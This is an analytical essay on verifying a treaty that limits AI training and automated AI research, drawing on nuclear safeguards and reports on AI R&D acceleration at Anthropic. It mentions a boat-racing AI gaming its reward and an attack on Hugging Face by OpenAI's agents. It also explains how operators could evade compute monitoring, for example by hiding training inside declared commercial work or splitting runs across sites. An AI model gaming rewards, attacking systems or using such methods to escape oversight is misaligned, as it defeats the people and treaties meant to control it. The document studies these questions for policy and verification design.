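A determined government can hide the scale of a large programme for years. The Soviet Union joined the 1975 treaty that banned biological weapons and, while it was in force, ran Biopreparat, a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff in dozens of facilities. The treaty had no inspectors. Western governments became suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the scale of the programme only when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain ten years later. Advocates of whistleblower schemes can cite Pasechnik, though tens of thousands of other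 staff kept quiet.

AI research is more like cryptography in the 1990s than flu research in 2012, because its methods are widely known and companies have strong commercial reasons to pursue it. As with flu research, though, only a few organisations can afford the largest experiments. A limit on those organisations might hold for a year or two, about the extra time Amodei asks for. Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last decades, and the record gives little reason to expect a limit to hold that long against a government that wanted to cheat.

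### Doubts about the danger itself

Some critics reject the nuclear model because they think there is nothing like a bomb to prevent. The Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group at Georgia Tech, summarised a paper in which its co-founder, Milton Mueller, traces fears of superintelligence to three mistakes: believing that machines can have a general intelligence like ours, that they have goals and an urge to survive, and that superior calculation would give them unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project (2026) dismissed Anthropic's case for being able to pause, noting that humanity had survived the three years since the Future of Life Institute's open letter and that American unemployment was only 4.3 percent.

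Unemployment is a poor test of this danger, since a company's models could design their successors without many people outside the company losing their jobs. The danger also requires only AI that is good at AI research, not humanlike general intelligence, and the evidence from 2026 on that point is against Mueller. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person four minutes, and that two years later they could do the same with tasks that take 12 hours. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude graded the results.

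Mueller's argument about goals is stronger. In an interview with Neuroscience News, he argued that AI always works towards an aim that people have set and that apparent disobedience comes from flawed instructions. He gave the example of an AI in a boat-racing game that circled the course collecting points instead of trying to win. That may well explain most misbehaviour, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been just as unwelcome if a badly specified goal had caused it. A developer who relies on such models to build the next one could also pass the flaw on to it.

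His doubt about physical power is harder to answer, because nothing in 2026 showed that a more intelligent model could take over factories or armies. Anthropic expects that even full recursive self-improvement would not immediately change industrial production or how societies organise themselves. Software is more exposed, as one of Anthropic's models found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in other people's programs in the first weeks of a company security project. So far this is evidence of a serious danger to computer systems, which is far less than unlimited control.

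The Internet Governance Project also warns that a moratorium that worked would mean "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". Scher, who takes the danger of AI seriously, concedes that governments could misuse his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A real drawback of Article IX is that it would track scientists, whereas the IAEA mostly tracks material and equipment.

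A narrower doubt is whether AI is improving itself yet. A researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) in the summer that people still decide which code the AI should improve and must check its work line by line. He thought an AI that couldn't judge its own results soundly might stall after the first round of improvement. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, published about three months later, shows that AI can speed up research a great deal while people still do the judging, but not that AI could do without them. If people are still needed, a secret project would have to employ skilled staff, any of whom might talk, and verification along the lines of Article IX could work. If they are not, verification would be hardest and a ban would matter most.

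## Whether computer chips can take the place of uranium

Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and buildings with enough cooling. Inspectors can count the chips but cannot physically measure an algorithm, so most proposals for verifying an AI treaty give chips the role that uranium has in nuclear safeguards. This works fairly well for large training runs, but much less well for automated research, which can get by with fewer chips and look like ordinary business.

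### Where the resemblance holds and where it fails

Belfield puts state-of-the-art AI chips at about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a register could leave out the chips in phones, cars and laptops. The supply of AI chips is also highly concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield.

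Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre, and could halt production at a handful of plants if tracking failed. In this respect, chips are easier to control than uranium. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this advantage may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

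Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look like other buildings. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15 percent. It searched for large sites using public sources, so intelligence agencies could do better. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

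A more basic difference from uranium is that chips, like centrifuges, are reusable. A chip used for a forbidden training run is still in its rack afterward, so an inspector who counts the hardware finds nothing wrong. Inspectors would need to account for the calculations the chips perform, which can't be counted afterward unless someone records them.

A trained model is also harder to contain than uranium, because a developer can copy it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the best openly available models fill about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training leaves copies on many machines, so a developer who deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copy remained. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could at least account for the uranium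 that had been in them. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, concludes that a ban has to take effect before anyone trains such a model.

Highly enriched uranium made in the 1960s is still usable, whereas Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within a few years. This difference would help inspectors less if a treaty stopped the development of better chips, as Article VIII of the draft would, because a secret stockpile would then keep its relative value until the chips broke down. Barnett also warns that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

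### Checking declared work step by step

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into four parts. They must establish that each declared job is what the operator says it is, that it obeys the rules, that the declared jobs account for everything the known data centres did, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The study covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

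Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, which are largely separate ways of gathering evidence of compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that log what they do, taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think any one layer could verify compliance alone if fully built, but they expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

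The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines most of these methods, beginning with a register of chips. It applies to every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find all such clusters, move them into declared sites and report their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction.

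The treaty then limits what anyone may do with the chips, according to the number of operations in a training run:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", training is prohibited.
- Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the "Strict Post-training Threshold", further training of an existing model is prohibited. This includes any model that someone trained before the treaty.
- Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the "Monitored Threshold", a developer must report the run in advance and obtain approval.
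- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a developer needs no approval and faces no monitoring.

The cluster limit and the training limits complement each other. Sixteen H100s, working at the speed Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore pass the lower threshold easily, but would have to run it for years to pass the higher one.

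For a run between the two thresholds, the developer would hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the half-trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

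Inspectors would next have to check that the approved job was the one that ran. In a method Ansari describes, the chips save snapshots of the model's weights at intervals. An inspector later picks a stretch between two snapshots, repeats the calculation on a computer both sides trust, and checks whether the result matches. The IAEA's sampling formula for containers works here too. If a record has 1,000 segments and the operator has falsified 50, rerunning 58 segments chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of including a false one. But Baker and colleagues say it is an open problem how to spot code and data designed to pass such a partial check.

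Rerunning a declared job shows that it took place, but the chips might also have done other work. Inspectors therefore need to account for all the computation, much as they account for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, and measurement error causes similar trouble. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a declared data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 30 days. If records and sensors left 1 percent of that unexplained, the gap would be 26 times the Monitored Threshold. At that rate, it would exceed the Strict Threshold in four months.

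Two studies from 2026 try to close this gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a data centre, which means recording a short code that changes if the data change. The operator would later have to show that the declared jobs match the recorded fingerprint. By design, the scheme does not check whether those jobs were allowed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses the electric current that feeds a chip to infer what the chip is doing. The measurements, taken on an Nvidia H200, include training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. This is a relevant kind of deception to test, but a treaty would need the method to work across many thousands of chips whose owner was trying to defeat it.

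If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. This fallback is dependable, but it would also stop commercial services that the treaty is meant to preserve, because they run on the same chips.

### What inspectors could use today

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways of controlling or monitoring AI hardware by how close they are to use. Some appear in more than one category because a simple version exists but a secure one does not.

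| Status in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; rough power monitoring; recognising training jobs when the operator cooperates; export controls; on-site inspection |
| Needs engineering | A register of chips; locating a chip by timing its replies to a signal; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Meters inside chips that count FLOP; proof that a declared training run is the one that took place; remote off-switches |
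| Only proposed | Training runs that cannot start without cryptographic approval from several governments; chips with built-in limits on how fast they can exchange data |

The measures ready for use mostly suit a regulator dealing with companies that obey the law, while a treaty between rivals most needs the measures in the third row. Ansari cites an estimate that building meters and similar controls into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that replacing enough old chips with the new ones would take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that adding devices to existing chips could be quicker, taking one to two years once the technology works.

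There is little evidence of how well even the usable measures detect cheating. One classifier recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody had systematically tested it on jobs disguised as something else. Ansari also found no published estimate of how often power monitoring misidentifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

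Ansari argues that monitoring hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector will later find. The IAEA's seals work the same way. A well-equipped state could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. The worse danger is that someone adds a hidden weakness at the factory, since every chip from that production line would have it.

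### Would monitoring chips reveal automated research?

Chip monitoring would detect large training runs better than any other part of AI development. Thousands of chips must exchange data constantly during such a run, which takes much faster connections than running a finished model. A developer who tried to hide a run at a declared site would have to evade several kinds of sensor as well as the inspectors.

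A training run designed by AI looks exactly like one designed by people. Monitoring would reveal the run, and inspectors who read the code might recognise a new technique, but neither would show whether a person or an AI devised it. Chip controls can stop a developer from building a successor model at scale, but they would therefore not detect the automated research that produced its design. That may be good enough if the purpose of a ban is to prevent more powerful models. Chip controls are much less useful for enforcing a rule such as Anthropic's waiting period, which temporarily forbids one particular model from helping with research.

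Small experiments are much harder to detect. Scher's estimate that eight chips were enough for about half of recent innovations comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power reported for each. A quarter required almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be shown to work without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, so a limit on cluster size would restrict them even though a limit on FLOP would not.

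The transformer shows that an important idea can take little computation to develop. Barnett estimates that all the training in the original 2017 paper took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unregistered could perform that many operations in about 42 minutes.

However, Barnett found that among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation of this kind would need 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, far above the treaty's limit for an unregistered cluster. His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale, so the total computation was higher. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save them, and those working under a ban would try to manage with fewer.

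Running AI research agents is the hardest activity to detect. An agent that improves a training program uses the same model, the same kind of server and about as much electricity as an agent that fixes an online shop. They differ in the text that goes in and out. The draft treaty does not restrict the use of existing models, because Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that those models were too weak to matter.

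Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a directly dangerous one. By that definition, the models now speeding up research at Anthropic may already be catastrophically dangerous if the next generation turns out to be directly dangerous. Governments would then need to control everyday use of AI as well as training.

Scher lists two ways to do this. Inspectors could examine what AI agents are asked to do and what they produce, probably using software to protect customers' privacy, or they could restrict chips to running only approved models. AI companies already screen requests for signs of work on biological weapons. But a request to make a training program faster resembles millions of ordinary programming requests, so a filter would either miss much of the research or block a lot of legitimate work. Restricting chips to approved models would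 be simpler, as long as no approved model was good at AI research. That condition would probably exclude the best programming models, which are among the most commercially valuable.

Both methods also depend on knowing where the chips are. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory in total, just enough for a one-terabyte model and some working space. The owner of a cluster too small to require registration could therefore run one of the best open models as a research agent, though probably only a modest number of copies at useful speed.

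Those agents would still have to test their ideas. If progress depends mostly on large experiments, a thousand AI researchers sharing 16 chips would spend most of their time waiting for results, and controlling chips would restrain automated research even if nobody detected it. But the agents could make a lot of progress undetected if clever reasoning can replace most experiments. Scher notes that it isn't clear from public evidence how far computing power limits frontier research.

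### Why a fixed limit weakens

A limit in FLOP is a stand-in for a limit on ability, and better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a training run can match one that was *g<sup>t</sup>* times larger at the start. A run one tenth the size of the old limit therefore catches up when *g<sup>t</sup>* = 10, or

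*t* = log 10 / log *g*

If efficiency doubles each year, this takes 3.3 years. The same arithmetic applies to the number of chips. The table includes both ends of the range that Barnett reports, 3 to 60 times a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A run one tenth the size matches the old limit after | One chip can do the work of the original 16 after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 4 years |
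| 3 times | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 8 months |

Nothing like this happened to uranium or plutonium. By the US government's public figure, a bomb needs only about a third less plutonium than the Nagasaki bomb used. The IAEA can keep its significant quantities unchanged for decades because physics limits how little material a bomb can use. Nobody knows what the corresponding limit is for AI.

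The calculation may overstate what someone could do with only a few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the measured gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scale. If this is right, much of the apparently steady invention resulted from larger computing budgets, and a developer restricted to small training runs would gain less than the average suggests. But the evidence rests partly on extrapolation and concerns the first phase of training, while developers now get many of their improvements from later phases.

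Officials could lower the limit as algorithms improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly and use broad tests of ability to decide by how much. If a new model matched an older one with a tenth of the computation, the panel would know that the limit had to fall. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which any member of the Executive Council could block the change. The panel would see only improvements that people disclosed or inspectors discovered, so a secret laboratory's algorithms would not affect the official limit. Each reduction would also bring more universities and small companies under supervision.

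Developers can also get around a limit on the size of a training run by adapting an existing model. Ansari notes that this typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the model's original training. Developers could therefore usually adapt a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the Strict Threshold, many of them free to download.

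A developer might also divide one run among many small sites. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which a run of 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10<sup>22</sup>. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so an internet provider would have little to notice. These models were well below the frontier, but Ansari thinks that if the technique keeps improving, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Milton Mueller, the sceptic of superintelligence, goes further, concluding that controlling AI computing would require total control of the world's distributed computers.

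### What would make chips an adequate substitute

The IAEA defines how much missing plutonium is significant, and a chip treaty would need a similar figure. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 400 H100s could reach the Strict Threshold in a month. That is roughly 0.002 percent of the world's frontier AI chips and far too few for satellites to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

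Chips could more easily take the place of uranium if the aim were only to prevent runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the level at which Belfield would add extra scrutiny. Such a run would take 10,000 H100s about four months, and a site that size is about the smallest that satellites reliably detect. But if algorithms became ten times more efficient, 1,000 chips could do equivalent work in the same time. Governments would therefore soon have to show that they could find nearly all existing clusters of about 1,000 chips, and not long afterwards those of a few hundred. A trial in one country could test this, with one team hiding clusters of various sizes and another looking for them using sales records, electricity data and interviews.

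The monitoring equipment would need a similar test. Teams with the resources of a government should try to hide forbidden training inside declared commercial work, then publish how often the sensors missed it and how often they raised a false alarm. Testing only with cooperative operators would not be enough, because the equipment has to detect operators who are trying to evade it.

For automated research, the most useful evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers had a large number of AI agents use a cluster of 16 chips to look for better training methods, then tested the best ideas at full scale. If few of the ideas worked, controlling chips would also control research. If many did, a treaty could account for every registered chip in the world and still not stop AI from improving itself.

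## Where to draw the line: enrichment levels and degrees of AI automation

Chip controls cannot show whether a person or an AI designed a training method. A ban on automated research therefore has to say how much automation it forbids, in terms an inspector can check. AI companies already use AI in every phase of their work, so banning all AI use would stop nearly everything they do. Nuclear negotiators have a similar problem, because the same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb material. They separate the two uses by the percentage of uranium-235, and the best-known dividing line is 20 percent.

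### What the levels mean

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235. Power-reactor fuel is enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapon designers prefer about 90 percent. Some companies developing new reactors want fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, known as HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium). Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent, and Iran has produced it at 60 percent. Any highly enriched uranium could be used in a weapon, as NTI's tutorial *Nuclear 101* explains, but a bomb needs more of it at lower enrichment.

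The NPT does not forbid any of these levels. American submarines and some research reactors run on uranium enriched above 90 percent. But the IAEA watches material above 20 percent more closely, using the smaller significant quantity and the one-month detection goal. Governments can also agree on their own ceiling. In the 2015 deal, Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride.

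### Why 20 percent

*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the 20 percent limit to a 1954 memorandum. President Eisenhower had offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful use, and the United States wanted to sell research reactors abroad. Its National Security Council required that the fuel be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had defined weapons grade. The task of defining it went to Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission.

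Hafstad reported that uranium below about 5 percent could not explode in any amount, and he considered 10 percent "safe in any quantity". For richer uranium he gave an approximate formula for the smallest amount that could produce an explosion of one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb:

kilograms of uranium = 2 / *C*<sup>1.7</sup>

where *C* is the fraction of uranium-235. This gives 31 kilograms at 20 percent and 2.3 kilograms at 93 percent.

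On these figures, 10 percent was the cautious choice. Hafstad recommended going up to 20 because research reactors work better on richer fuel. At 20 percent, a reactor needed only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than the American reactors that used weapon-grade fuel, so customers would lose little. He thought making a bomb from such fuel would "require the utmost ingenuity". As a precaution, he also proposed that no country hold more of it than his formula allowed.

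The limit on quantity soon failed. A typical exported reactor held 20 to 30 kilograms of 20 percent uranium in its core, so the first delivery of replacement fuel would take the customer over the 31-kilogram limit. In 1958 the United States dropped the percentage limit as well and began to export weapon-grade fuel, almost 18 tons of it by 1978. It then returned to the 20 percent limit because of worries about proliferation, but nobody revived the limit on quantity.

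A better technical argument for 20 percent than Hafstad's is that fuel with less uranium-235 contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium in the reactor. A very low limit therefore reduces the uranium-235 but increases the plutonium. Glaser (2005), in *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion*, counted both bomb materials when he reviewed the case for a level just under 20 percent.

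Specialists still disagree about where the enrichment limit should be. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20 percent, and they wanted to lower the civilian limit to 10 or 12 percent. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, were unconvinced and want the limit to balance the risk against the usefulness of the reactors that a lower limit would rule out. According to *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, American national laboratories have described a HALEU weapon in reports as impractical but not impossible. On physical grounds, a limit much below 5 percent would be pointless and one near 90 percent would come too late, but physics doesn't settle where in between the limit should be. Governments chose 20 percent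 partly because it was commercially convenient, and it has lasted because they agreed on it.

### How much of the work lies below the line

Operators measure the effort of enrichment in separative work. Suppose a plant takes in *F* kilograms of uranium with a fraction *f* of uranium-235, and turns it into *P* kilograms of product at *p* and *W* kilograms of waste at *w*. The separative work is

work = *P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

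*V* is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as either isotope becomes purer, so the formula measures how far the plant has separated the two. The result is in kilograms, which the industry calls separative work units. No uranium is lost, so the amounts of feed and waste follow from *F* = *P* + *W* and *F*·*f* = *P*·*p* + *W*·*w*.

One significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium is 27.8 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment. Producing it from natural uranium at 0.711 percent by weight, with waste at 0.3 percent, would take about 5,360 separative work units and 6,060 kilograms of feed. The table shows how much of that work is complete at each enrichment level along the way.

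| Level of enrichment | Uranium still in the process | Share of the work completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0 |
| 3.67 percent | 739 kg | 64 percent |
| 5 percent | 530 kg | 71 percent |
| 10 percent | 257 kg | 83 percent |
| 20 percent | 127 kg | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | 28 kg | 100 percent |

Most of the work comes early because enriching uranium means removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment, 19 are left, and at 20 percent, four. A plant that enriches uranium to 5 percent for ordinary reactor fuel has therefore removed more than 85 percent of the uranium-238.

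A country with a stockpile of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent has done nine-tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb, though the material is still far below weapon grade. Even under the 3.67 percent ceiling, Iran could do nearly two-thirds of that work on whatever uranium it was allowed to keep, so the limit on its stockpile mattered as much as the limit on enrichment. The IAEA also monitors material well below 20 percent, so that threshold is not the only protection.

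### Four tests for an AI line

The 20 percent line is a compromise, but it has practical advantages that a line for AI research would also need. An outsider can measure enrichment from a small sample, and a state cannot easily make 60 percent uranium look like 5 percent. The percentage has some connection to danger, since a bomb needs less material as enrichment rises, and its meaning has not changed since 1954.

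Several measures of AI automation might serve as a counterpart, and none of them passes all four tests.

| Possible line | Can an outsider measure it? | Is it hard to game? | Is it tied to danger? | Is it stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 20 percent | Yes, from a sample | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Share of code written by AI | Only from company records | No | Weakly | No, leading companies are far along it |
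| Length of tasks AI can complete | Yes, with access to the model | Partly | Moderately | Partly, as testers must keep replacing the tasks |
| Speed-up of research | Only with deep access, and imprecisely | Partly | Strongly | No, the baseline becomes hypothetical |
| Spending on compute and on staff | Yes, from audited accounts | Mostly | Weakly | No, prices change |
| Whether people choose the research directions | Only through logs and interviews | No | Strongly | Yes |

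### Counting code

The share of code written by AI is the figure that companies quote most. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. That figure covers only production code, and Anthropic's method of attributing lines to Claude has gaps. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14 measures that companies and governments could track, reports that Google put its own share of new code at 50 percent. Without a common definition, no one can tell how much of the difference between the two companies is real.

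A legal limit on this share would be easy to evade, because engineers could ask a model how to write a function and then type it in themselves. The measure also doesn't distinguish a new training algorithm from a change to the colour of a button.

Output per engineer is no better a measure of automation. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The discussion under an analysis of the rise by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, brought out another problem. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting results, and every experiment needs both. Even if coding became instant, they could run only twice as many experiments, so they would need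 only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means either that AI has sped up the other half too, or that people now produce code they would not have bothered with before. Anthropic's examples of such extra work include more than 800 fixes to a class of errors that, by one engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years.

Surveying staff does not settle how much AI speeds up their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey of this kind, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Employees would also have a reason to give a regulator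 low answers if they knew that high ones could halt their work.

Spending is easier to audit than opinion, because accountants already check invoices and payrolls, and falsifying them is a crime. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking compute as a share of all spending on AI research, and the share of a company's compute that goes to each activity. But spending on compute also rises when a company buys a larger cluster for training. The compute that a company uses to run its own AI agents is a better sign of automation, but somebody has to decide which agents are doing research. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report these figures to governments in confidence. That is a sensible way to notice a trend, but the figures would be a poor basis for a ban.

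### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This is the closest thing AI has to an enrichment percentage, because it is a single number that an outsider with access to the model can measure without reading the company's records.

However, it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models had reached 27 hours in November 2026. On that trend, they would pass a legal limit of 40 hours, a working week, in about two months, though such a limit might have looked cautious at the time.

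The scale is also less firm than a percentage of uranium-235. Earlier in the year METR found that one of Anthropic's models could work for at least 16 hours, near the most that METR's tasks could then measure, and METR has since had to build harder ones. In the full title of its November update, METR describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Sixteen hours on the old tasks may not equal 16 hours on the new ones. Chan and colleagues list other weaknesses of such tests: questions can leak into training data, results depend on the software around the model, and real research has vaguer goals than any test.

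A limit on time horizons would also apply to models, whereas a ban on automated research applies to how people use them. Governments would still have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, the problem the measurement was supposed to solve.

### How fast research is going

A line based on the pace of progress comes closer to what supporters of a ban fear, that AI will improve faster than anyone can respond. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best attempt so far to measure that pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

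The main measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because other companies tune theirs more closely to the benchmarks. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work.

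If a law had forbidden research at more than twice the old pace, this evidence could not have shown whether Anthropic was breaking it. By contrast, a laboratory can easily tell uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, the usual upper limit for HALEU, from uranium enriched to 21 percent. METR's interval ran from well below two to well above it, even though METR had far more access than most regulators would get. An outsider without that access would probably have found less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of publicly released models alone could support the view that the rate had barely changed, apart from a single jump. The faster trend became clear only with the models Anthropic had kept internal.

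The evidence Anthropic withheld from publication might not settle the matter. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of it had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it.

Even a precise measurement would leave open which quantity should be twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a model's ability depends on both compute and algorithms. If compute keeps growing as before and overall progress becomes twice as fast, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. If algorithms accounted for between half and two-thirds of past progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for error.

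Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, labour must speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, so a two- to threefold gain requires a speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises her guess to about 10 times because good ideas become harder to find, though she calls it very uncertain. Her estimate would change a good deal if experiments mattered more than labour. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. A law that referred to a "twofold acceleration" without defining it could mean anything from Anthropic's position in 2026 to one it had passed long before.

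A limit on research speed also needs a baseline, and each year it becomes harder to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. By Cotra's reasoning, AI help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, because ideas get harder to find. A company could therefore automate its research almost completely without accelerating further, and so stay within the limit.

### A company at its own threshold

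Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, already contains a line of this kind, a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if overall progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs.

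In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

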